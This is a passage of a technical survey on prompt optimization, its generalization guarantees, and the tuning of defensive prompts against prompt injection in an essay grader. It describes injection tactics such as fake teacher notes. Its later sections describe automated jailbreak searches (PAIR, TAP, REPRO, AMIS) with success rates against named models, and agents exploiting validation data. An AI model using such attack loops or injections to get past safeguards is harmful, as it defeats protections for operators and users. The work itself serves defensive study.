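For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 40 examples (the number of training articles in AEGIS) and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 3.8. This is uninformative, because two scores can never differ by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 57,700 examples.

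The bound is large mostly because the optimizer could have chosen from so many prompts. If someone had written 50 prompts in advance and the optimizer had only picked the best, $\ln 50$ would replace $L \ln V$ and the bound for 40 examples would be 0.29. For a single prompt written in advance, it would be 0.19.

The simple bound, which counts every possible string, is close to the best possible in the worst case. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound of the same form for transformers, the networks behind current language models, and a lower bound that matches it up to smaller factors. (A hard prompt is one made of ordinary tokens.) They conclude that the number of examples must exceed the length of the prompt, but this leaves out some large constants. For the 100-token prompt and a gap of 0.1, their formula requires about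 945,000 examples, 16 times as many as the simple bound.

With 40 examples and the same vocabulary, the lower bound implies that a 15-token prompt can overfit almost completely. For some model and some source of examples, there is a 90% chance that some 15-token prompt scores at least 90 points higher on the 40 examples than on the source as a whole. In the proof, each possible set of examples has its own prompt, which makes the model answer those examples correctly and no others. Nobody trains chatbots to behave this way, so better guarantees are possible for ordinary models and readable prompts, but they need an extra assumption.

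### Giving plausible prompts a head start

PAC-Bayes bounds supply one. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before tuning, give each prompt a prior probability $P(p)$, and allow it a share $\delta P(p)$ of the total chance of error instead of an equal share. The same derivation then gives a simple bound of this kind:

$$\hat R(p) - R(p) \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(p)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

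If all $V^L$ prompts are equally likely, this reduces to the earlier bound. But a language model can be a much better prior, because it assigns a natural sentence a far higher probability than a random string.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested the idea on classifying online comments as hate speech. They modified ProTeGi to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound on the error, using only 150 to 300 examples. Their informative prior was a language model given a short text saying the prompt would be about hate speech. The optimizer produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a probability of about one in 37 million under this prior. A random string of five tokens would have a probability of one in $10^{25}$.

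The bound guaranteed, with 90% confidence, an error of at most 46.8%, compared with 88.2% at best with an empty prior. Both bounds are "non-vacuous", meaning below 100%. But the actual test error was 11.2%, and Madras and colleagues accept that the guarantee is still too loose to be of much use. With the same prior probability in the simple formula above, the number of examples needed for a gap of 0.1 falls from 57,700 to about 1,020. With 40 examples, the gap could still be as large as 0.5.

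When optimizing for accuracy alone, ProTeGi produced a much longer question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. It had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1%. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so this only suggests that the longer prompt overfitted. Still, it fits the theory, in which each improbable detail requires more data to support it. An operator who adds an exception for each missed attack improves the training score but weakens the guarantee that the prompt will generalize.

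The prior must also be independent of the examples used to evaluate the prompt. Madras and colleagues allow a prior learned from part of the data, but then only the remaining examples count toward $N$.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether successful strategies are short. They had Claude agents develop machine-learning models using a validation set. Another agent summarized each strategy in a few tokens, and a fresh agent tried to rebuild the model from only the summary and the training data. Summaries of 32 tokens largely preserved the performance. The team then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data, and the advantage disappeared when another agent rebuilt the model from a short summary. This test flagged every checkpoint that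 exploited the validation data, along with 9% of those that did not.

Someone could test a defensive prompt in a similar way, by cutting it to one sentence and checking whether it still blocks the attacks. The short version should still work if the prompt states a general rule, but not if it is a long list of patches. However, if every attack in the test were a fake note from the teacher, a one-sentence patch against such notes would also block them.

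### Choosing repeatedly on the same examples

The counting bound holds for all prompts at once, and so does the PAC-Bayes bound if its prior is fixed in advance, so an optimizer can search as long as it likes without invalidating them. But an operator with 40 essays learns little or nothing from either bound. The margin of 0.19 for 40 examples does not cover the validation score that the operator will be tempted to trust instead. That margin applies to a prompt chosen in advance, and an optimizer chooses its final prompt through many comparisons on the same 40 essays.

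*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false progress. The first two are luck in picking the best of several candidates and luck over many rounds of testing, both of which standard corrections for multiple tests address. The third is that the editor writes later candidates in response to earlier results, which partly fits them to the validation set. The corrections don't cover this because they assume that the candidates don't depend on the data used to test them.

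In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, keeping any rewrite that scored higher on a fixed selection set. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out examples by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

They found the same problem in GEPA. With 16 validation examples, GEPA's validation score rose by 38.8 points on a question-classification task, while held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. On a set of banking queries, the validation score rose by 18.8 points and held-out accuracy by only 1.2. A larger validation set made the reported gains much more accurate but did not make GEPA's prompts detectably better. So a small set may mislead the operator about how good the prompt is more than it worsens the prompt. Even 100 examples can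 be too few to detect a small gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* estimates that when GEPA chose among nine prompts on 100 HotpotQA questions, selection noise was about 3.8 points, larger than the validation gain of 1.3.

Hu and Tang's remedy is to score the first and last prompts on 64 examples not used in selection. In their loops, this removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

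Sun and colleagues offer a stricter remedy, REUSE, which lets an optimizer use the same evaluation set in every round. The optimizer learns only whether each candidate was accepted and sees no scores or failed examples from that set. REUSE can therefore count the possible sequences of accept-or-reject decisions and require stronger evidence as that number grows. With a probability the operator chooses, every accepted change is a real improvement. In experiments on a data-classification task, false acceptances fell from as many as 20.7% under other methods to zero, with almost no loss in final performance. But the evaluation sets had 2,000 or 10,000 examples.

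Forty essays would be too few for REUSE. Suppose it compares four candidates per round at a 5% error level and uses half its error allowance for the acceptance test. In the first round, a new prompt would have to correct at least ten of the old prompt's mistakes and make no new ones. The essay detector's first prompt made only nine mistakes, so REUSE would reject even a perfect replacement. The critic would also need a separate set of failures to read.

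### Where the guarantees stop

All these statistical guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the tuning examples. A security guarantee must also hold for inputs that an attacker chooses.

Suppose the tuning attacks come from a distribution $D$ and the attacks in service come from $Q$. For a score between 0 and 1, the change of source can add as much as the total variation distance to the gap:

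$$\hat R_D(p) - R_Q(p) \leq \varepsilon + \mathrm{TV}(D,Q)$$

If every attack in deployment is of a kind absent from tuning, the distance is 1 and the guarantee is vacuous, even with a million tuning examples. The prompt may still work if it contains a rule that covers the new attacks, but that would be because of the rule's content, not the sample size.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) states this limit explicitly. Its method certifies that a detection prompt keeps missed attacks below a chosen level, but a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate. The certificate does not cover adaptive attackers. Of the four tests, it predicts only the result of the same-attacker test. The reach of any theoretical guarantee for a tuned defense likewise depends on which attacks it covers. This includes the guarantees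 claimed for Robust Prompt Optimization, which tunes defensive text against attacks.

### Who moves last

A guarantee against an attacker who chooses the inputs has to start from a different objective. As before, let $S(a,d)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds against defense $d$. Let $F(d)$ be the share of honest inputs that the defense wrongly blocks, and let $\lambda$ be the weight the operator puts on such mistakes. The defender's problem is

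$$\min_d \Bigl[\max_a S(a,d) + \lambda F(d)\Bigr]$$

This is a minimax objective: the defender minimizes the damage from the worst attack. The order of the moves matters. Here are invented success rates for two attacks against two detection prompts that block equally few honest essays:

| | Fake note from the teacher | Conditional statement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt against false authority | 10% | 80% |
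| Prompt against conditional statements | 80% | 10% |

If the defender has to commit to one prompt and the attacker sees it, the attacker picks the other kind of attack and succeeds 80% of the time. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the matching prompt and holds the rate to 10%. In general,

$$\max_a \min_d S(a,d) \leq \min_d \max_a S(a,d)$$

so moving last never hurts. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) studies both orders for classifiers facing inputs altered to fool them. It describes the case in which the defender knows the attack as not very realistic, but useful as a lower bound on the risk.

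A defender who tunes a prompt on a fixed collection of attacks moves last, but in deployment the attacker usually does, so the attack success rate measured after tuning is optimistic. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender, as leader, commits to a move and the attacker sees it before responding. An operator can patch the prompt after an attack, but the attacker can then respond to the patch.

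Randomness can remove the advantage of moving last. If the defender in the table picks one of the two prompts by a coin toss for each essay, either attack succeeds 45% of the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin toss. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves a general version for classifiers: when both sides can randomize, the value of the game is the same whichever side moves first. The 45% applies to a single attempt, and a student who submits the same attack twice and keeps the better mark succeeds about 70% of the time.

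### A game of disguises

Real attackers have far more than two options because they can combine tricks. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which an attacker disguises a harmful intent by combining $k$ skills, such as role-play, metaphor or a little-used language. Ten skills give 10 single disguises, 45 pairs and 120 triples.

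The defender has a budget $c$ of effort to divide among pairs of intents and disguises. Effort $r_{i,t}$ on intent $i$ in disguise $t$ may also help against disguise $s$, to a degree $T_{t\to s}$. The chance of stopping intent $i$ in disguise $s$ is

$$a_{i,s} = \min\Bigl\{1,\ \sum_t T_{t\to s}\, r_{i,t}\Bigr\}$$

The attacker knows these chances and uses the weakest disguise for each intent. An attack that gets past the defense counts as a full success, no matter how garbled the answer is.

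Wu and colleagues then solve the case in which effort against one disguise does nothing against any other. The defender's best plan is to spend the whole budget on the most likely intent, which has probability $p_{\max}$, and spread it evenly over the $n_k$ possible disguises. If the defender left any disguise less protected, the attacker would use it. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the attacker's success rate is

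$$J^* = 1 - \frac{c}{n_k}\,p_{\max}$$

With a single intent and a defense budget of 5, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time using single skills, 89% using pairs and 96% using triples. A larger budget barely helps the defender because the number of combinations grows so quickly. The defender does worst when all intents are equally likely.

The conclusion that tuned defenses fail follows largely from the assumption about transfer. The numbers $T_{t\to s}$ determine whether a defense acts as a general rule or a patch, and setting them to zero between different disguises makes every defense a patch. If a rule against one disguise worked equally well against all of them, one unit of effort would stop the single intent completely, whatever the number of combinations. The game shows how much depends on transfer, but only experiments can show how much transfer real prompts achieve. Wu and colleagues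 also note that adding skills can make the answer less useful to the attacker, which the basic game ignores.

They derive an optimal defense that changes what the attacker believes. The defender pretends to accept some harmful requests but returns harmless, uninformative answers. The attacker concludes that the disguise used in those requests works and concentrates on it, and the defender does the same. The attacker's success rate then no longer depends on the number of disguises. With 20 equally likely intents, a defense budget of 5 and pairs of skills as disguises, that rate falls from 99.4% to 75%. With a budget of 20, it would fall to zero.

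The result assumes that the attacker can't tell a fake success from a real one. That is plausible when someone asks for information they can't check. It is much less plausible when an attacker injects an instruction for an assistant to send an email, since they can see whether it arrives. The essay grader could show a false 10/10 during practice runs, but this would also mislead any honest student whose essay it misclassified as an attack.

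## Controlled experiments on the optimizers, without an attacker

Puzzles and exam questions have fixed answers and don't change in response to a prompt, so an experimenter can corrupt an optimizer's feedback, withhold it, or run the loop ten times as long, and measure the effect. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) did all three in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They had first tried to build on the gradient analogy, and began testing it only after many variations of that project.

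### Wrong answers and missing answers

Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every step: answering the questions, criticizing the answers and rewriting the prompts. The questions came from three sets: GPQA Diamond, which has 198 expert-level science questions; Web of Lies, which has puzzles about who is lying; and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented operators. Each run went through 30 training questions in ten batches of three. In unvalidated runs, the optimizer adopted every new prompt without testing it. In validated runs, it wrote three prompts per batch and adopted the best one only if it scored higher than the current prompt on 50 other questions. Validated runs use far more tokens, so the researchers did only five for each setting, compared with 30 unvalidated runs. The study still used about $42,500 worth of tokens.

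TextGrad passes criticism back in stages, with one call criticizing the answers, another criticizing the prompt and a third editing the prompt. If criticism worked like a gradient, this should work better than a single call that reads the marked answers and writes a new prompt. Staged criticism did significantly better in one of six comparisons, on Web of Lies without validation (p = 0.0037, so a difference that large would arise about four times in 1,000 if the methods were equally good). On Multistep Arithmetic without validation, the single call seemed to do better, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

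They also gave the optimizer wrong answers to learn from. On GPQA they marked the next option in the list as correct, on Web of Lies they used a random answer, and on Multistep Arithmetic they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer. A neural network trained by gradient descent would learn such errors, but the prompt optimizer showed no significant loss of accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. Leaving the answers out caused a significant loss only on Web of Lies without validation.

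Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly finds general advice, such as reasoning step by step, keeping answers within the length limit or not concluding "unknown". It rarely draws a lesson from any single question, so a wrong answer to one matters little. The examples still help. Asking Claude to rephrase the prompt without seeing any examples had no effect. Asking it to improve the prompt helped on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, but the full loop did better on Multistep Arithmetic and, without validation, on Web of Lies.

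To check for overfitting, they ran the loop for 100 steps, passing over the same 30 questions ten times. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after the first and tenth passes, and they found no sign of memorized questions in the prompts. When the training answers were wrong, the prompts didn't reproduce those either. They ran this test only five times per dataset. They note that an older experiment with OPRO found steady improvement over many steps, and that the difference may be because current models write a fairly complex prompt on the first step and have less left to add.

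The study's main weakness is its statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. For a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, Melcer and colleagues put the power at 0.79 for comparisons between unvalidated runs and only 0.12 for those between validated runs. With validation, any one comparison would miss a large loss from wrong answers about seven times in eight. The result for unvalidated runs is better supported, but few operators would choose to tune that way, since most optimizers validate. In one exploratory test, wrong answers in the validation set also reduced accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic, which is plausible because a wrong validation answer can directly decide which prompt is kept.

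A larger follow-up on Web of Lies ran the optimizer 40 times without validation and 15 times with it for each number of candidates per batch, from one to five. Validation helped with five candidates but not with one, even though the optimizer could still reject a single candidate that made things worse. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from having more prompts to choose from, which fits Chen's finding that trying many prompts can match GEPA on simple tasks.

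A few accidentally mislabeled essays in a tuning set probably do little harm, but the same may not be true of deliberate mislabeling. The wrong answers on two of the three datasets were random, so they contained no false rule to learn, whereas someone who wanted to corrupt a defensive prompt would repeat the same falsehood. One run on Web of Lies shows how a falsehood can end up in the prompt.

### The prompt that ruled out "unknown"

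Each Web of Lies puzzle asks whether three characters are telling the truth, and the answer for each is yes, no or unknown. Few characters' status is impossible to determine, and Claude was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". Melcer and colleagues took one of the best prompts, removed each of its eight main sections in turn, and then tested each section alone. The improvement came from the third section, which told Claude that the puzzles always have definitive answers and that any temptation to say "unknown" was a sign to dig deeper.

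The claim about the puzzles is false, but it raised overall accuracy because it lowered accuracy only on the few puzzles where "unknown" was correct and raised it on all the others. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking", meaning that the prompt exploits how often each answer occurs.

They traced the claim to its source. In this run, a separate critic scored the answers without seeing the correct ones, which were used only to improve the critic's own prompt. In one batch, Claude answered "unknown" for every character. The critic scored one of these answers zero and asserted that all three characters in the puzzle told the truth, although one character's status could not be determined. The next call produced the conclusion that the puzzles are meant to have definitive answers, and the editor wrote this into the prompt. Two rounds later, the warning was in capital letters. When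 the criticism included the correct answers directly, the optimizer usually produced more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown", but Claude often still gave up early and scored lower.

An attack detector could exploit class frequencies in the same way. Suppose an operator tunes one on 100 essays, five of which contain injections, and scores it by the share of essays it classifies correctly. With invented numbers:

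| Detection prompt | Attacks flagged | Honest essays let through | Share correct | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence in each essay | 4 of 5 | 85 of 95 | 89% | 85% |
| Adds that essays are practically always honest | 1 of 5 | 94 of 95 | 95% | 59% |

The optimizer would keep the prompt that scores 95%, even though it misses four out of five attacks. If the tuning set were mostly attacks, as a collection from security testers might be, the same scoring would favor a prompt that flags nearly everything. Giving equal weight to the true positive and true negative rates corrects for imbalance between the two classes, but not within them. If 18 of 20 injections are fake notes from a teacher, a prompt can still raise its score by stating that injections always claim some authority.

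On Web of Lies, the exploit keeps working because undeterminable characters stay rare regardless of the prompt. Attackers, however, can change how often each kind of injection appears, so once students discover that a detector relies on one kind never happening, they can send that kind every time.

### Prompts that grow long and narrow

Melcer and colleagues tested each prompt on the kind of question it was tuned for, but *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed the task between tuning and testing. It tuned prompts on three tasks: deducing the order of three objects from clues, tracking three objects through a series of swaps, and solving grade-school math problems from GSM8K. It then tested the prompts on the same two puzzles with five and seven objects, and on two other sets of math problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. During tuning, a small Qwen model followed the prompts while GPT-4o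 criticized and edited them. The tests used four other small open models, so the model changed as well as the task.

Fu and colleagues argue that tuned prompts transfer badly when they become both long and narrow. They define the inefficiency of a prompt $p$ as

$$\mathcal I(p) = |p|\,\bigl(1-\bar s(p)\bigr)$$

where $|p|$ is its length in tokens and $\bar s(p)$, between 0 and 1, is the average scope of its instructions, meaning how relevant they are across the whole range of inputs. An instruction to list every item before counting has a scope near 1 in a counting task. An instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables has a scope near 0. To take invented values, a prompt of 100 tokens with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20, and one of 300 tokens with a scope of 0.4 has an inefficiency of 180. A long prompt made up of broad rules does well on this measure. Fu and colleagues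 never calculate it, because scope is hard to measure. Their optimizer, TextReg, measures length exactly and asks a model only whether an edit has made the prompt narrower.

TextReg adds three stages to TextGrad's loop:

1. Before the edit, a model classifies each criticism as a general rule, a patch for particular cases or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also consults a list of rules from earlier rounds, since a correction that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
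2. After the edit, TextReg checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% or become narrower. If it has, a model writes advice on how to shorten or generalize it.
3. In the next edit, the criticism determines what has to change, and the advice affects only how the editor words the change.

TextReg beat TextGrad in 23 of 24 combinations of test model and task. The largest gain was 11.8 points, from 46.1% to 57.9%, for Phi-3.5-Mini on deduction with five objects. But an untuned prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 57.0% there, so nearly all of the gain came from avoiding the drop in accuracy that TextGrad caused. The table averages results over the four test models. Its "extra calls" column gives results for TextGrad when it chooses among eight rewrites per step, which brings its use of GPT-4o up to TextReg's.

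| Test task | Untuned prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, extra calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Deduction, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

TextGrad's prompts hurt performance on the harder deduction puzzles but improved it on the harder tracking puzzles. Giving TextGrad extra calls closed about two-thirds of its gap with TextReg, so much of TextReg's advantage came from more computation. The remaining gap averages 2.3 points, mostly from a single task.

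Moving the prompts to a different model also widened TextReg's lead over TextGrad. On seven-object tracking with Llama-3-8B, the lead was 10.3 points with prompts tuned on Qwen and 3.2 points with prompts tuned on Llama-3-8B itself.

Narrow prompts can score well on the original task. On new three-object puzzles, TextGrad scored 92.2% in deduction and 89.8% in tracking, compared with 91.5% and 86.0% for TextReg. An operator who tested only on three-object puzzles would have picked TextGrad's prompts. Over 12 steps, those prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, while their accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%, averaged over two of the test models. TextReg's prompts grew to 160 tokens and reached 47.0%. Shortness alone doesn't explain the difference, because another optimizer, REVOLVE, ended with 131 tokens and scored 43.9%.

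The same-attacker test for a defensive prompt corresponds to the three-object puzzles. The TextReg results suggest that tuning can raise a prompt's score on that test by adding clauses that are useless or harmful elsewhere.

### Repairs that break what worked

In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline without changing the task. They had an optimizer learn only from questions the model got wrong with the current prompt. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 88.9%, then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps, by which time the prompt was over 1,000 tokens long. In another run, a prompt for general yes-or-no questions came to include a definition of "project" that distinguished TV shows, movies, specials and spinoffs. Learning from correct answers was no better. In one example, criticism of a single correct answer produced a prompt that scored 38.5%.

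Their method, STEVE, learns only from failures but tests each repair for side effects. It collects examples that the original prompt handled correctly and draws 20 of them at each step. If a new prompt improves the success rate on four failed examples by $I$ and lowers it on those 20 by $R$, the prompt is eligible only if

$$I - \lambda_t\max(0,R) > 0, \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t$$

At the first step ($t=0$), a prompt that fixes one of the four failures may break up to three of the 20 successes, because $0.25 - 1.5\times 0.15$ is just above zero. By the twelfth step, it may break at most one.

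This check would be easy to add to a detector by including honest essays and previously caught attacks among the 20 examples. The detector could then adopt a new rule against conditional statements only if it still caught those attacks and passed most of the honest essays. The check cannot protect against kinds of attack missing from the examples.

In the original tests, with GPT-3.5 following the prompts, the check raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.5 points on three tasks. Those test sets had only 100 questions each, and the results varied in ways that are hard to explain. On object counting, STEVE scored 92.0% with five examples in the check, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40, so some of the advantage of the chosen setting may be luck. With GPT-5.4-mini, STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard symbolic tasks. On the two tasks with 800 or more test questions, it led by only 0.5 and 0.1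 points, although scores on one of them were already near the maximum.

*DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also reports this instability. On GSM8K, the results of tuning with TextGrad varied widely with the random seed, and accuracy was about ten points higher on the training questions than on the validation questions. The DLPO optimizer limits how many sentences an edit may change, as a crude step size, and asks the editor to simplify the prompt. In prompts tuned on GSM8K, simplification raised accuracy on object counting from 81.0% to 87.2%, but by only 0.7 to 2.6 points on three sets of math problems. The object-counting gain is uncertain because that score had a standard deviation of up to 14 points between seeds in similar runs.

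### When the selection score misleads

A bad edit can pass even a check on separate examples. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* tests GEPA alongside SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice that the model reads before each question. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. On HotpotQA with Qwen3.8-27B, it accepted one of 20 edits, which raised the selection score by 15.6 points. On 500 held-out questions, the edited document scored 3.2 points below a one-line prompt.

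Luck in choosing among candidates may not fully explain that reversal. SkillOpt started at 62.0% on the selection set, whereas the one-line prompt scored 82.2% on the held-out questions. A gap that large suggests that the two measurements differed in more than their questions. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, SkillOpt accepted an edit that raised the selection score by 0.8 points but lowered the held-out score by 6.2 points. The edit instructed the model to use complete phrases, so it would answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the expected answer was "8,211".

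GEPA fared better, though one of its successes looks different up close. Besides its gain on competition math with DeepSeek, it raised Qwen's accuracy there by 7.6 points. An audit of the DeepSeek results found 18 problems that went from wrong to right. In 12 of them, the original prompt had let the model use up its token limit without giving a readable answer. In the other six, the original answer was equivalent to the correct one but in the wrong format, such as 106 where the scorer expected 106 degrees. The audit found no case in which GEPA's prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. (The Qwen results did not get the same audit.)

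Finishing on time and in the right format helps an operator whose script reads the last line of a response. But a detector that improved only in these ways would be no better at recognizing attacks. Anyone who tunes a defensive prompt should read the cases that changed from failure to success, as well as count them.

### Why the results differ, and what an attacker would change

The experiments disagree less than they first appear to, because they changed different things between tuning and testing.

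| Study | Tested on | Model following the prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melcer and colleagues | New questions of the same kind | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No overfitting in 100 steps |
| Fu and colleagues | Harder puzzles and other math problems | Four small open models | TextGrad did harm on harder deduction puzzles |
| Xu, Li and colleagues | New questions of the same kind | Mainly GPT-3.5 | Accuracy rose and then fell when learning only from failures |
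| *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* | New questions of the same kind | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B | GEPA's math gains held up; SkillOpt's HotpotQA gains reversed |

The change of task accounts for much of the disagreement between the Melcer and Fu studies. Fu and colleagues also found that TextGrad's prompts did well on new puzzles of the original size, so from either study we would expect a tuned defensive prompt to pass the same-attacker test. The change of task can't explain the decline that Xu, Li and colleagues found on familiar questions. The feedback probably contributed to that decline, since they showed the optimizer only failures, while Melcer and colleagues used ordinary batches that included correct answers.

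The model's strength may also matter. When Fu and colleagues tested their prompts on a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, TextReg's lead over TextGrad shrank to between 1.0 and 2.2 points. A stronger model may be better at ignoring clauses that don't apply. However, scores on two of the four tests were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

Adding objects to a puzzle is also a mild change, because a procedure that tracks three objects will track seven if the model applies it carefully. In security terms, this is closer to a longer fake note from the teacher than to the solved math exercise that contained a request for the grader to give the higher of two marks. Good results on larger puzzles are therefore weak evidence about the new-attack test. Poor results may not carry over to detectors either. In a counting puzzle, an irrelevant rule can interfere with the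 one procedure that gives the answer, whereas a detector can treat its rules as separate checks, so a narrow rule may cause only a few false alarms.

One optimizer does prepare for the worst case, but not the one an attacker would cause. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, describe sharpness-aware prompt evolution, which rewords a prompt in several ways, finds the version that does worst and revises the prompt with that failure in mind. If $B(p)$ is the set of close paraphrases of $p$ and $L$ is the error, it looks for

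$$\min_p \max_{p'\in B(p)} L(p')$$

This improved on TextGrad by up to 14 points on a tracking task with Llama 3 8B, and by at most 2.6 points on GSM8K. The formula resembles the defender's minimax problem, but here the maximum is over versions of the operator's prompt, whereas an attacker rewrites the essay and leaves that prompt unchanged.

None of the other studies searches for a worst case. They report average accuracy on questions that someone chose without looking at the prompt, and an average that is excellent for puzzles can be too low for a defense. If a detector catches 95% of attacks, a student who makes 80 independent submissions will almost certainly get one past it. A student who learned from the failures would need fewer attempts, but fixed puzzles can't show how many fewer.

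## Experiments that turn the optimizer to attack

### GEPA in reverse

The clearest example of using an optimizer to cause failures comes from ordinary mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues kept GEPA's loop but rewarded it for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini do worse on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. To prevent GEPA from simply instructing the model to answer wrongly, they required the prompt to keep everything needed to solve the task and not contradict it. GEPA could still add distractions such as trivia.

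Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to evolve one instruction on problems from 2022 to 2024, then placed it before each of the 30 problems from 2025. Over five runs per problem, the share of correct answers fell from 76% with the plain prompt to 10% with the instruction. Because the test problems were new, the drop was not only due to quirks of the questions used to evolve the instruction.

The result is weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability, though. Both the plain prompt and the one with added trivia told GPT-5 Mini to end with its answer in a fixed format, written with a placeholder where the answer should go. With the trivia added, the model ended most responses with the placeholder itself, and it may have solved many of those problems correctly. In the DeepSeek audit, by contrast, GEPA's prompt raised the score by fixing unfinished and badly formatted answers. Because the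 plain prompt had the same format rule, Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of that rule and the trivia. Randomly chosen trivia might have had some of the same effect, and testing that would show how much the search contributed.

The experiment lets the optimizer write where the operator's instructions go, which most outsiders cannot do. But it shows that a search can find harmful text that contains nothing hostile. A filter that looks for malicious content would be unlikely to stop it.

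### From PAIR to REPRO

Attackers were using similar loops before GEPA. In PAIR, one model writes a jailbreak, a judge scores the target's response, and the first model reads the result and tries again, using about 20 queries per forbidden request. TAP explores several lines of attack as branches of a tree and prunes the unpromising ones. On AdvBench, a standard collection of forbidden requests, TAP succeeded on 84% against GPT-4 but on none against Llama-2-7B, where PAIR succeeded on 4%. The later AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies that it reuses across sessions. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) adds recombination. It holds 24 attacks at a time, has a model combine the strengths of the best ones, and uses a bandit method to choose which kind of rewriting to try next. The model that writes the attacks is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

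### How much the criticism contributes

REPRO's nearest equivalent to a critic is a component that analyzes failures. It sorts each refusal into one of six types, ranks the strategies to try next, and records which ones have already failed on that request. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the value of this component and three others by removing each one separately. Each version of REPRO had up to 100 rounds for each of 50 forbidden requests.

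| Version of REPRO | Success on GPT-4o-mini | Success on Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 98% |
| No failure analysis | 100% | 94% |
| No recombination | 90% | 90% |
| Random choice of strategy | 88% | 90% |
| Best attacks not carried over | 90% | 94% |

Removing the failure analysis made no measurable difference. The four-point drop on Llama amounts to two requests, which could easily be chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the component may need longer searches to show a benefit, which is possible but untested.

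The experiment could have missed a real benefit. On GPT-4o-mini, the version without failure analysis already succeeded on every request, so the complete version could not do better. Each version ran only once, and no comparison with the complete version was significant after correction for multiple tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that detecting differences of the size they saw would take 93 to 140 requests. Removing failure analysis also left some criticism in place, because a model still reviewed each new attack before REPRO sent it to the target. The result is therefore evidence against one elaborate form of criticism, tested at one budget.

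In the 211 REPRO searches with surviving logs, the median was 24 queries, the usual size of the starting population. More than half of the searches therefore ended before the optimizer could learn from any failure. In most of REPRO's runs, up to eight of the 24 starting attacks came from earlier successes on other requests, so a search starting from nothing might take longer. Criticism could only help in the remaining searches, some of which were much harder, and the longest took 5,589 queries.

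AMIS, the attack optimizer in *Align to Misalign* (Koo, Kim and Kim, 2025), has no separate critic. Like OPRO, it has a model write new attempts from the highest-scoring earlier ones. It reached a success rate of 88% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 100% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Written criticism was evidently not essential, which fits Chen's results on ordinary tasks. Without a version that adds a critic, we can't tell whether criticism would have made AMIS faster.

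### When the judge ends the search

Alotaibi and Ahmed report a 100% success rate on all 36 models they tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. That figure depends on the stopping rule. A small model, Qwen3-8B, judges every response, and the search on a request ends when this judge accepts one. The results use the same verdict, so if the judge wrongly accepts a harmless response, the request counts as a success and the search on it does not resume.

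Even a fairly accurate judge can produce a very high success rate this way. Suppose it wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success is 21% after 24 responses and 95% after 300. A long enough search would show almost complete success against a model that had never given a harmful answer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this problem and made two checks. They graded accepted attacks using the published instructions of two benchmarks, though not the benchmarks' own judge models, and all the attacks passed. They also had GPT-4 and a larger Mistral model judge 365 stored responses. From the disagreements, they conclude that Qwen3-8B was the strictest of the three judges and that a different judge would have raised REPRO's success rate.

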